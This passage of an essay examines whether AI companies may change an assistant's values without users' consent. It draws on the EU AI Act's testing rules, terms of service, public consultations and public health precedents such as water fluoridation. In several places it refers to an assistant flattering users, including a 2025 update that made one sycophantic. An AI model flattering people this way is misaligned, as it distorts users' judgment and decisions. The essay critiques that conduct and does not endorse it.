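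But his reasons still apply strongly to people who don't use the assistant. A daughter who agrees to try a version that gives blunter advice about families can't consent on her father's behalf. This suggests asking each user for consent and seeking collective approval for the effects on other people.

A national parliament could approve a value change for its own country, but a government with a say over an assistant's moral defaults might use it to make the assistant praise the government. It would be safer for a public body to approve the conditions of a trial, such as its size, its length and who can stop it, without writing the values itself. Even then, the body could refuse trials of values it disliked.

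### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union already requires something like this for a limited class of AI systems. Article 60 of its AI Act lets companies test high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, an annotated copy of the current text, lists the conditions. The company submits a plan to a national regulator, and if the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, this usually counts as approval. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. It must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and make sure that people can reverse or disregard what the system decides. The regulator can inspect the test without warning, and the company is liable for any damage.

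People in the test also have to give informed consent, unless the test is for law enforcement and asking for consent would make it impossible. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, a law firm's copy of the next article, lists what people must be told before they consent, including the purpose of the test, how long they will take part, and their right to refuse or to leave at any time without giving a reason. They also get a dated copy of their consent.

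Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a few days earlier, extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products and let countries allow similar tests for others. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can sell a recruitment system without meeting those requirements, so it has less reason to go through the testing procedure first.

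A general-purpose assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, so these two articles don't cover a change in how it talks about quarrels. Under them, a firm testing a recruitment system on 400 applicants in Lyon would need a plan, an end date and 400 consents, while a company changing the advice it gives to 1.2 billion people would need none of these. The Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for, which makes some sense because a user can ignore advice but an applicant can't ignore a rejection. Still, some people will follow the advice, and if a wife has apologized to a violent husband because of it, the recommendation can't be "reversed".

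Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July changes, still has this wording. Neither exemption covers a live test on ChatGPT, a commercial product already on the market. The company therefore can't escape the Act by calling the test research, but it can avoid Articles 60 and 61 without a research exemption.

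The amendments also made the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most assistants built by the same company as their underlying model. The office can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to give it access to a system. These powers could help it find out what went wrong after a release, but that is different from requiring an ethics committee's approval beforehand.

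### Review boards for companies

In 2013, the year before the outcry over Facebook's experiment, the American law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards". At each company that studied its customers, a small committee with members trained in fields such as law and engineering would check planned studies against principles fixed in advance. He modeled the idea on university review boards but expected companies to run their own.

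Ethics review would slow down software releases, which is one objection to it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a 30-day wait before each one would have taken up nearly half the time between them. A company that runs thousands of A/B tests couldn't send them all to a committee. But most of those tests have nothing to do with values, so a board could concentrate on changes in how the assistant responds to matters like self-harm or family breakdown. The company could correct a known danger at once and explain itself to the board afterwards. For other value changes, a month doesn't seem long when a default may stay in place for more than a year.

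A more serious worry is that the company would control its own board. Employees on the board would depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 despite some employees' doubts. Outside members would help, but they would also need power, which Zurich's ethics committee lacked. The board is unlikely to be much use if it can't delay a popular release.

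Mollen compares compulsory review with voluntary measures such as advisory boards and ethics training. Compulsory rules give companies a concrete reason to comply, but they cost money to enforce and can reduce ethics to filling in forms. Voluntary measures may lead researchers to care about the people they study, but they offer those people little protection if a company ignores the measures. He thinks the two can work together. For changes to an AI system's values, though, voluntary review is likely to fail in the cases that matter most, when following good advice would lose the company daily users.

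If only tests needed approval, a company could also avoid review by releasing a change to everyone without testing it, calling the test routine maintenance, or moving the test to a country with weaker rules. The Michigan checklist case shows how easily regulators can discourage measurement instead of risk.

A change to an assistant's values should probably trigger review whether or not the company plans to measure anything. A small test with volunteers could get approval in a few days, while a release to a billion people would need the results of earlier tests. Testing would then be the quickest way to a wide release. A company could still change a default secretly, but outsiders who asked the assistant the same questions every week might notice.

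## Whether accepting terms of service is consent to a change in values

An AI company that faces no ethics committee can still argue that its users agreed. Everyone with an account has accepted terms of service that let the company change the product. If this acceptance is valid consent, the company doesn't need moral experimentalism to justify what it does to its users, because consent can make it permissible to do things to people that would otherwise be wrong.

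### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to update its services, for instance because of "changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services". OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact you", and anyone who doesn't agree to a change "must stop using our Services". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are blunter: "Our Services are novel and will change." Anthropic may modify them "at any time without notice to you". Google promises in its *Terms of Service* (2026) to give reasonable notice of material changes that "negatively impact your use of our services", except in urgent situations.

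A promise to announce harmful changes helps only if the company knows a change is harmful. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was an improvement, so a promise like Google's would have given users no warning of the flattery.

The companies mostly describe research as something they do with data. OpenAI may use conversations to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. It also uses personal data to "conduct research", according to its *US privacy policy* (2026), but under its terms of use that policy isn't part of the agreement. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to "advance our safety research". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "measure performance" among the uses of people's data. The clearest reference to testing is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), under which the company offers alpha, preview and beta features "to allow testing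 and evaluation". Someone using the ordinary app would be unlikely to learn from this that she might be in an A/B test.

None of the companies mentions changing its model's values in these clauses. The closest they come is a disclaimer, in which all three warn that the assistant's answers may not reflect the company's own views. This is reasonable for a stray mistake but misleading for a default the company trained into the model on purpose. A user who read the disclaimer might conclude that the company had no influence on whether the assistant tells her to forgive her sister.

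Other companies' terms are similar. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six AI services as they stood in November 2025, including DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people separately annotated each service's terms, and an adjudicator helped them settle disagreements. All six sets of terms allowed the company to change the service without notice, and none clearly described the service's features.

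European Union law treats a term as potentially unfair if it lets a seller alter a product "unilaterally without a valid reason". Pandit and colleagues think these terms may fail that test. A company making its assistant safer would presumably have a valid reason, so the answer could depend on the change. Pandit and colleagues also argue that a reason should count only if users benefit from the change and know about it.

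### The parts of valid consent

Medical ethics requires consent to be informed, voluntary and given by someone able to decide. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, set this beside European data protection law, under which consent must also be specific and people can withdraw it at any time. Leaving aside the ability to decide, valid consent therefore needs disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, specificity and freedom to withdraw. (The ability to decide matters too, since OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission.)

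Disclosure means telling people what they are agreeing to. The terms of service tell users that the service will change, but not how. Similarly, a patient who signed a hospital form saying only that surgeons might operate from time to time would know little about what they had agreed to.

Few people understand terms of service, because few read them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 74 percent skipped the privacy policy. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should have taken around 15 minutes to read, and 93 percent accepted them. Of the students, 98 percent missed clauses requiring them to share their data with the National Security Agency and give up their first-born child as payment.

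Real shoppers seem no more careful than students signing up for a study. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Google tells its users, "We know it's tempting to skip these Terms of Service".

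Skipping the terms of service is often sensible, since users can't negotiate them. Even someone who studied every clause about changes to the service wouldn't know how next month's model will respond to a question about a family quarrel.

Accepting terms of service meets the requirement that consent be voluntary better than it meets the other requirements. Most people don't have to use an assistant, and many would manage without one. They have less choice than it seems, though, because all six services in Pandit and colleagues' study reserved the same right to change without notice.

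Consent has to be given to something specific. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of an actor who lets a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks. The resulting model could also make his voice endorse a politician, which he never agreed to. They conclude that generative AI makes informed consent impossible, because nobody can foresee everything a model might produce. That goes too far for value changes, because a company releasing a new default usually knows what it was trying to change and can admit that it doesn't know all the effects. But a user who accepted the terms in 2023 can't have agreed to a default that the company designed in 2026.

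Users can withdraw by closing their accounts. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, consumers in the European Economic Area can also withdraw from the agreement within 14 days of accepting it, but a later change in values doesn't restart that period. Users have to notice such a change before they can object to it, and those who object may have to give up the whole assistant, including the parts they like. A patient who leaves a drug trial, by contrast, can normally go back to ordinary treatment.

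### Agreeing to a product, a test or an influence

Suppose a woman often asks an assistant about her brother, who keeps borrowing money from her. She has agreed to use the product. If she opts out of training, the company will stop training on her conversations, but she will still get the assistant's new defaults. She might separately volunteer for a month-long test of a blunter version. Or she might agree to keep getting advice from an assistant that now puts family loyalty first, without anyone measuring the effects.

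She could reasonably agree to any of the later three and refuse the others. Facebook conflated two of them when it treated acceptance of its data policy as consent to its emotional contagion experiment. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it treated permission to learn from a woman's conversations as permission to change the advice she gets.

Companies already ask users for separate consent to some uses of their data. Google relies on users' consent for Gemini's memory feature and for using their audio recordings to improve its services. It says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads, and promises to tell them clearly if this changes. It could also promise to tell them clearly if the assistant's values change. Anthropic's mid-2026 privacy policy added a description of study participation data, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks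 to Claude accounts*, but that description doesn't cover how a study might affect someone's opinions.

People don't need permission for every kind of influence. A friend can recommend a novel that changes your mind about marriage without asking your permission. The case for asking is stronger when you rely on an adviser whose leanings have changed in a way you can't easily see. If the woman's lawyer had recently decided that siblings should almost never sue each other, she would want to know before taking his advice about the loans.

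### A worker, a widower and a father

In a hypothetical case, a housing officer's employer requires her to use an assistant to write to tenants who are behind on their rent. After an update, its drafts mention eviction in the first paragraph. She thinks this is cruel, but she can't refuse the tool without risking her job. She can rewrite the letters, though her manager expects 60 a day.

OpenAI makes its business customers responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents from End Users". When the end user is an employee, this leaves her employer, who has the most power over her answer, to ask for her consent. An employer may even gain control of a worker's personal account if she opened it with a work email address, although OpenAI says that it or the employer will tell her.

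Employers impose letter templates on staff all the time, so her lack of consent doesn't by itself make the new default wrong. But an officer can argue with the manager who chose a template, and here the manager may not know why the letters have become harsher. The tenants who get the letters haven't agreed to anything either. The AI company should at least tell the employer what changed, and the employer should give staff a way to object.

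The second case is a widower who talks to an assistant most evenings about his late wife. The company retires the version he knows, and the new one keeps suggesting a bereavement group. OpenAI tells its European users that it doesn't promise to offer its services "in their current form for any particular period of time". Under terms like these, he can't say the company broke a promise. But we can't infer from his accepting the old version whether he accepts the new one. He can use the new version or stop, but he can't keep the old one, as many people found when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

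He can't reasonably expect the company to run the old model forever either, just as a restaurant's regulars can't forbid it to change cooks. The new version may also be better for him. The company probably doesn't need his consent to retire a model, but it owes him some warning and an honest account of how the replacement differs, because otherwise he may think the assistant has grown tired of him.

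The hardest case is the father whose daughter stopped speaking to him on her assistant's advice. He has never accepted any terms, and his daughter's agreement doesn't cover him. Google's terms "don't create any legal rights for other people".

Still, he has no veto over whom she asks for advice, and she wouldn't need his permission to see a therapist. His better complaint is that a company changed the advice going to a great many families at once, and nobody had to consider people like him. Steven Boykey Sidley argues in his Daily Maverick column, *Crossed Wires*, that the public has a legitimate claim on how a system is governed if it shapes billions of lives. Sidley wants a vote but admits he has no idea what question people would vote on. This is a serious problem, because a yes-or-no question about how assistants should discuss fathers would settle very little.

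### In defense of the terms

A company could defend its terms by pointing out that adults accept open-ended services all the time. Someone who pays for a year of piano lessons doesn't approve each lesson in advance. If an assistant asked permission for every adjustment, users would soon click through the requests as quickly as they click through the terms.

This is a good reason not to ask about small changes. But an open-ended agreement usually has limits that both sides understand. The piano pupil has accepted new pieces, and perhaps a new teacher, but she hasn't accepted a teacher who tells her she could turn professional just to keep her paying. Terms of service set no such limits on an assistant's values. A company could add some. For example, it could reserve the right to adjust the assistant's tone but promise to ask users before making it take sides in their family disputes.

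Newspapers offer a second comparison, because they change their editorial line without asking readers. A paper that has supported one party for decades can endorse the other, and its readers can only complain or cancel. They haven't consented to the new line, but the paper doesn't need their consent. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a company may change its assistant's values without anyone's agreement, which the company would have to defend without relying on the terms of service.

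An editorial is also public, like a textbook, so readers notice when a newspaper changes its position, and rival papers mock it. A newspaper may tell you how to vote, but it doesn't usually use what you told it last week about your husband to advise you on whether to leave him.

The company would argue last that users can leave. This protects them when a change is obvious, as the flattery of April 2025 was, and they can often take their conversations with them. OpenAI, for example, lets users export their ChatGPT history. But leaving, like a rollback, doesn't undo what people have already done, and someone who comes to like being flattered won't want to leave. Anyone who moves to a rival will probably have to accept another clause that lets the rival change its service without telling them.

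The company might add that it warned people. Under OpenAI's terms, users rely on its answers at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. Where the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The man with the café can learn from these clauses that an answer may be wrong, but not that the assistant has started to praise people's plans more than it did last week. He would need to know about that change to discount the praise.

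### Notice, volunteers and a choice of versions

A useful notice would be short and arrive when the default changed. It might say, "From Monday, the assistant will disagree with you more often about personal decisions," and show an old and a new answer to the same question. Users could understand this in 20 seconds, less time than the students in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's study spent on the terms. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates.

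But a notice, like the promises in the terms, can't describe a change the company hasn't detected. Too many notices would train people to ignore them, so a company should save them for the changes most likely to affect important decisions. A notice gives people a chance to refuse a change only if they can do something about it.

Opt-in testing comes much closer to real consent. The company could tell volunteers what the test is for, how long it lasts and what is still unknown. Volunteers could leave and return to the ordinary version the same day. The company could still assign versions at random, because telling people they are in a test needn't reveal which version they have.

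If one user in 1,000 volunteered for the test, an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users would have 1.2 million volunteers. A harm that affected one person in 100,000 would affect about 12 of them, so the test might show that the harm exists but would measure it poorly. Volunteers are also likely to be more curious and less fragile than other users. Once the test is over, the company still has to decide what to do about everyone who didn't volunteer, whatever the volunteers agreed to.

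A company could also let people choose between versions. The woman whose brother borrows money might pick an assistant that puts family first, and the widower might keep one that lets him talk. People would have more control over how the assistant influences them, and could reverse their choice without giving up the product. The company would need to describe the versions honestly and not, for example, call a flattering one "Supportive".

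Many people never change a setting, so the company would still choose for most users by setting the default. Some of those who did choose would choose badly. If a man knowingly picks an assistant that will praise his business plans, he has consented to the praise, and there is a case for letting adults do this. That case is weaker if he is in a manic episode and may not be able to decide sensibly. The housing officer would get no choice unless her employer allowed one, and the father would still be affected by whatever his daughter picked.

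### Asking the public

Some companies have asked groups of people what an AI system's values should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, drew up principles for a model from the views of about 1,000 Americans. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals, according to Anthropic's report, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas.

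Little of this reached the product, though Anthropic did draw on the exercise to add a principle about respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution in 2024. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Claude's users had no part in it. Yet in one week in 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Anthropic could evidently have asked users about a draft constitution too.

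OpenAI's first attempt was similar. In 2023 it paid 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the program, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025, *Collective alignment* described how OpenAI had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec, and revised some of the places where they disagreed. This is a better example of public opinion changing a model's intended values, although OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

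Meta has tried the slower method of group discussion. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Discussion gives people time to hear objections, which a survey doesn't. Landemore wants companies to combine very large AI-run consultations with live discussions and citizens' assemblies. She is wary of relying on AI alone to interpret what people say, because *The Economist* compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. A model that summarized a billion people's opinions might make those people sound more secular or individualist than they are.

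None of these exercises produced consent in the ordinary sense. A thousand Americans can't agree to something on behalf of a user in Lagos, and most of the questions were about general principles rather than a change the company was about to release. An exercise about a specific change would be more useful. Before releasing the version that is more likely to advise people to cut off relatives, a company could show a few hundred people how the old and new versions answer the same prompts, let them question its staff, and ask them whether to release it.

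The group should include people who don't use the assistant. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which members learn about a proposed use of data and decide on it together. In one scenario, a company doesn't know whether its users' earlier consent covers feeding their data to generative AI, and the data includes photos of people who never had a chance to agree. The paper also argues for including groups that AI systems have harmed in the past. For a change in how an assistant talks about families, the assembly could include estranged parents and adult children who were right to leave. Unless a public body has to approve the change, the assembly may be the only chance for anyone like the father to speak before the release. His influence would depend on whether the company had agreed beforehand to follow the assembly's decision.

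## Public health measures imposed without individual consent

An AI company whose users haven't validly consented to a change in values could point out that some public health measures also go ahead without each person's consent. *Water fluoridation today* (Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 467 million people, 190 million of them in the United States, get water with added fluoride, a mineral that helps prevent tooth decay. Many countries also require millers to add folic acid, a B vitamin that prevents some birth defects, to flour. If these measures are justified, a change that reaches everyone isn't wrong merely because it lacks each person's consent. The company would still have to show that its release shares the features that justify these measures.

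### Conditions for acting without consent

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, give five conditions for a public health measure that overrides something people normally have a claim to, such as liberty or privacy:

1. Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect people's health.
2. Proportionality: the likely benefits outweigh what people lose.
3. Necessity: no reasonable alternative would achieve the goal without overriding anyone's claims.
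4. Least infringement: of the measures that would work, this one intrudes least.
5. Public justification: the authorities explain their reasons to the people affected.

Some of the ten co-authors thought "necessity" was too strong a word, but they all wanted a condition like it, because effectiveness and proportionality alone would let officials do anything whose benefits exceeded its burdens.

In *Public health* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, proposed an "intervention ladder" that ranks measures by how intrusive they are. It has eight rungs, and measures on higher rungs need stronger justification. The table gives examples for tooth decay and for an assistant that flatters people.

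| Rung, from lowest to highest | Tooth decay | A flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or only monitor | Count decayed teeth | Count flattering answers |
| Provide information | Teach children to brush | Warn users that it flatters |
| Enable choice | Hand out free toothpaste | Offer a blunt version |
| Change the default | Sell fluoridated salt unless customers ask for plain | Make the blunt version standard, with a switch |
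| Offer incentives | Pay families to visit a dentist | Give extra messages to people who pick the blunt version |
| Add disincentives | Tax sugary drinks | Charge for the flattering version |
| Restrict choice | Ban sweets from school shops | Keep the flattering version from under-18s |
| Eliminate choice | Fluoridate the only water supply | Withdraw the flattering version for everyone |

An unannounced release of new values to every user belongs more than halfway up the ladder, even if the company calls it a change of default, which the council places halfway. The council's example of a changed default is a restaurant that serves something healthier than chips unless the customer asks for chips. The diner can see what is on her plate, but a user who doesn't know that her assistant has changed can't ask for the old version, even if a setting would restore it.

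The ethicist Angus Dawson argues in *Snakes and Ladders* (2016) that the ladder is likely to produce bad decisions and that it conflicts with the council's own view of the state as a steward of people's health. Because the ladder ranks measures only by how much they interfere with choice, it makes doing nothing seem to need no defense. Leaving a town's lead pipes in the ground, for example, would be on the lowest rung. The ladder is still useful for noticing that a gentler measure might have worked, as long as nobody assumes the bottom rung is safe.

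### Grand Rapids and Muskegon

Researchers knew a good deal about fluoride before anyone added it to a water supply, because some water contains it naturally. In the 1930s and early 1940s, H. Trendley Dean and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health found much less decay in towns whose water had about one milligram per liter, and only faint marks on people's teeth. Lennon's *One in a million* also describes a study of a higher dose, in long-term residents of Bartlett, Texas, where the water contained eight milligrams per liter. Some had bone changes visible on X-rays, but the researchers found no clinically significant harm apart from marked teeth.

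On January 25, 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, began raising the fluoride in its water to one milligram per liter. Muskegon, a nearby city with the same water source, added none and served as the control. Dentists had examined 28,614 children aged 4 to 16 in Grand Rapids and then examined 7,786 in Muskegon, as a baseline for comparison with children examined in later years. The researchers also studied Aurora, Illinois, whose water had contained about 1.2 milligrams per liter for decades, to see the effects of lifelong exposure.

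Arnold, Dean and Knutson, in *Effect of Fluoridated Public Water Supplies On Dental Caries Prevalence*, reported the results after six and a half years. Six-year-olds in Grand Rapids had 66.6 percent fewer decayed, missing or filled permanent teeth than six-year-olds there had at the start. For 16-year-olds, who had grown most of their teeth before 1945, the drop was 18.1 percent. In Muskegon the drops ranged from 1.5 to 15.5 percent, with no consistent pattern by age.

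Muskegon, the control city, helped the researchers separate the effect of fluoride from other changes. At the start, nine-year-olds in Grand Rapids had 3.12 more affected teeth than six-year-olds, and by 1951 this gap had shrunk to 1.78. In Muskegon it shrank only from 3.00 to 2.72. If whatever helped Muskegon's children helped those in Grand Rapids equally, fluoride accounts for a little over one tooth per child. This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide, because there was only one city on each side and the dentists knew which city they were in, though not which children had lived there all their lives.

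Muskegon's officials saw the results and began fluoridating their water in July 1951. The US Public Health Service had endorsed fluoridation in 1950, when the oldest children who had drunk fluoridated water from birth were five and had hardly any permanent teeth. After 15 years, Grand Rapids children aged 12 to 14 had 50 to 63 percent less tooth decay, but by then the researchers could compare them only with the city's children from before 1945. By 1960, about 50 million Americans were drinking fluoridated water.

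It's hard to blame Muskegon for ending the comparison, since continuing it would have meant letting its own children's teeth decay. But the benefit showed up within a few years, and a slower harm might not have. Losing the control city early made such harms harder to find. An AI company would face the same temptation to end a comparison early if a new default raised its users' ratings within a week.

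### Reviews and reversals since 2024

The medical evidence organization Cochrane updated its review of water fluoridation in October 2024. Cochrane's *Does adding fluoride to water supplies prevent tooth decay?* reports that in studies conducted after 1975, when fluoride toothpaste became common, fluoridated water prevented an average of about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth per child, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. Older studies had found a clear and important effect. None of the 157 studies in the review was randomized. Cochrane also estimated that at 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per liter, the level American authorities now recommend, about 12 percent of people have marks on their teeth that bother them.

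Rugg-Gunn and colleagues, who favor fluoridation, reply that Cochrane's figures put this at 8 percent where water contains almost no fluoride, so fluoridation adds only about four percentage points. They also cite English data in which under-19s in areas with the most fluoride had 60 percent fewer hospital admissions to have decayed teeth pulled than those in areas with the least, though those areas may differ in other ways too. They argue that water and toothpaste each add to the other's effect. If so, the question under "least infringement" is whether the extra benefit from water is worth giving fluoride to people who don't want it. That is much harder to decide in a town where nearly every child brushes with fluoride toothpaste than it was in 1945.

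The dispute over fluoride's safety is mostly about children's brains. In August 2024, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per liter, about twice the American level of 0.7, is associated with lower IQ in children. The program's *Fluoride Exposure* adds that there were too few data to tell whether 0.7 milligrams has any such effect. Some researchers are more worried. The meeting report *International fluoride symposium* points out that among the best studies, the association appeared even below 1.5 milligrams.

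The most relevant American evidence suggests otherwise. In *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026) studied 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. After adjusting for family and school background, they found no sign that those who had grown up with fluoridated water had lower IQs at 16 or did worse on cognitive tests up to age 80. They inferred exposure from where people had lived, a crude measure that could hide a small effect, but their results make a large one unlikely.

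American policy on fluoride changed faster than the evidence did. In 2024 a federal judge, Edward Chen, ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act on fluoride in drinking water. He found that it posed "an unreasonable risk" of harm, but not that it was certain to be harmful (Courthouse News). In May 2026 an appeals court threw out his order without deciding whether the risk was real, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

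In March 2025, Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation. WUSF (2025) reported that about 1.6 million people there were due to lose fluoridated water. Florida followed in July, after its governor called fluoride "forced medication" (KFF Health News' *Florida Set To Ban Fluoride In Public Drinking Water*). Legislators in at least 19 other states introduced similar bills that year, according to ProPublica. The EPA has brought forward its fluoride assessment, which wasn't due until 2030. By August 2026 it had got as far as publishing its method (EPA's *Fluoride in Drinking Water*).

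Fluoridation is still a contested precedent after 81 years. A company that relies on it should notice that the benefit shrank because people's habits changed, and that officials needed new studies to find this out. People's habits are changing much faster with AI than they did with toothpaste.

### Folic acid in flour

Folic acid is a better precedent. It helps prevent neural tube defects such as spina bifida, in which a baby's spine doesn't close properly in the womb. In a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1991, researchers randomly assigned women who had already had an affected pregnancy to take folic acid or not. Six of the women who took it had another affected pregnancy, compared with 21 of a similar number who didn't take it. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so clear.

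Advising women to take folic acid pills doesn't work well enough, because the neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, before many women know they are pregnant. This makes the argument for necessity stronger than it is for fluoride. The United States and Canada made folic acid compulsory in many grain products in 1998. Philippe De Wals and colleagues (2007) studied 1.9 million births in seven Canadian provinces and found that the rate of neural tube defects fell by 46 percent after fortification, from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 births. They had no unfortified provinces for comparison, but the randomized trial had already shown that folic acid prevents these defects.

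Britain waited much longer to act on its own researchers' trial. Millers there must start adding folic acid to most white and brown flour on December 13, 2026, 35 years after the trial. Britain hesitated partly because folic acid can hide anemia, a sign doctors use to detect vitamin B12 deficiency, which is most common among older people. Fortification therefore exposes some people to a small risk for the sake of other people's babies. They can avoid most of that risk by buying wholemeal bread, which the rule exempts.

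### Consent when a trial covers a whole town

Researchers can't fluoridate every second house on a street, because the houses share a pipe. To randomize, they have to assign whole towns, schools or clinics, which is called a cluster randomized trial. Berner-Rodoreda, McMahon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* that some of these trials still leave people a choice. A patient can decline a screening test that her clinic has started to offer, but she can avoid her town's water only by buying bottled water.

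Researchers interviewed 58 health experts in Tanzania, Bangladesh and Germany about consent in public health trials. One interviewer asked a German doctor to imagine a trial that fluoridated Stuttgart's water, and asked who should consent. The doctor said the people affected should, then realized this meant everyone in Stuttgart, and decided experts would have to settle it. Experts in all three countries agreed that people should at least hear about a trial beforehand. They also thought a risky trial needed individual consent or something like a referendum.

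The Ottawa Statement, which an international group of ethicists and trial researchers published in 2012, says researchers should get consent from each participant unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee may do so only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and its risks are minimal. A mayor or hospital director may have the authority to let a trial go ahead in a community, but can't consent on behalf of the people in it. Researchers should ask for that official's permission when the trial could substantially affect the community's interests.

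Most tests of an AI assistant would fail the feasibility condition, because the company can ask each user first. The Ottawa rules fit better when a company wants to study effects between people. To learn what happens when both partners in a quarrel get the apologizing version, it might have to assign versions by town. It could then ask the mayor for permission, but a mayor seems to have no authority over how couples in the town make up.

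Berner-Rodoreda and colleagues quote a more permissive argument that researchers testing a government policy don't need individual consent if the government has a right to rule over that area of policy and the data collection respects people's autonomy. A city council has some right to decide what goes into the water, but an AI company has no right to rule over anything, so this argument doesn't exempt it from needing consent.

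### Where a value change differs

Fluoridation and folic acid fortification prevent tooth decay and spina bifida, which nearly everyone agrees are bad, whereas people disagree about how often an AI assistant should advise a daughter to forgive her father. There is also much less evidence about the effects of an assistant's values. H. Trendley Dean could study people who had drunk naturally fluoridated water all their lives before he recommended fluoridation, but no town has used a flattering assistant long enough for a comparable study.

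Fluoridation took 15 years to reach 50 million Americans, and even now it reaches well under half as many people as use ChatGPT in a week. A change to ChatGPT's default behavior could reach more than 50 million people within a day. Fluoridation's slow spread was only partly deliberate, and health officials endorsed fluoridation sooner than they should have. But a town that was unsure could wait to see the results in other towns, and users don't have that option if an AI company changes everyone's default at once.

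The people who decide whether to fluoridate water are accountable to those who drink it. Before Utah banned fluoridation, its towns and counties needed a majority vote to start or stop it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation* (2025). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics favored this kind of arrangement in *Public health*. It wanted public health programs to avoid measures that lack both individual consent and an adequate mandate, and thought local or regional voters should decide about fluoride because the need for it and opinions about it vary.

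Democratic control doesn't guarantee good decisions. Warren and colleagues complain that politicians who ended fluoridation relied on a review that mostly concerned far higher doses. But democratic control does give the losing side a way to try again. Calgary, in Canada, stopped fluoridating in 2011. Kumar, Moss and colleagues note in *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling* that children's teeth got worse and their IQ scores didn't improve. In 2021 the city's voters chose to bring fluoride back, but an AI company's users have no similar vote on its system's values.

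Calgary could learn from stopping fluoridation partly because other cities continued it. Hong Kong lowered its fluoride level when more children developed marks on their teeth, and later raised it again. Singapore uses about half as much fluoride as Britain because people drink more water in a hot climate. Childress and colleagues thought it reasonable for different American states to try different approaches, so long as each was morally acceptable. Utah's ban is as uniform as a compulsory program would be. ASDWA's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Fluoridation in Drinking Water* (2025), from the association of state water regulators, notes that the ban took the decision away from communities that wanted fluoride as well as those that didn't.

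An AI assistant is easier to avoid than fluoridated water, which favors the company in this comparison. Bottled water costs money, and a family that buys it will probably still cook with tap water. Most people can stop using an assistant tomorrow, though it is harder for them to check what they are avoiding. A water supplier can tell residents how much fluoride is in the water, but no such number describes how an assistant responds to questions about family quarrels. An assistant can also affect people who don't use it. A woman who drinks fluoridated water doesn't expose her father to it, but advice she gets from an assistant may lead her to cut off contact with him.

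### Teeth and moral judgment

Fluoridation may change people's teeth, but someone who has drunk fluoridated water for 30 years can still criticize the policy as well as anybody else. An AI assistant, however, can change the standards by which its users judge it, as any flattering adviser can. A measure that affects how people think could also affect their ability to object to it. This may be why the claim that fluoridation lowers IQ has done the policy so much more political damage than the marks on people's teeth, which are far better established.

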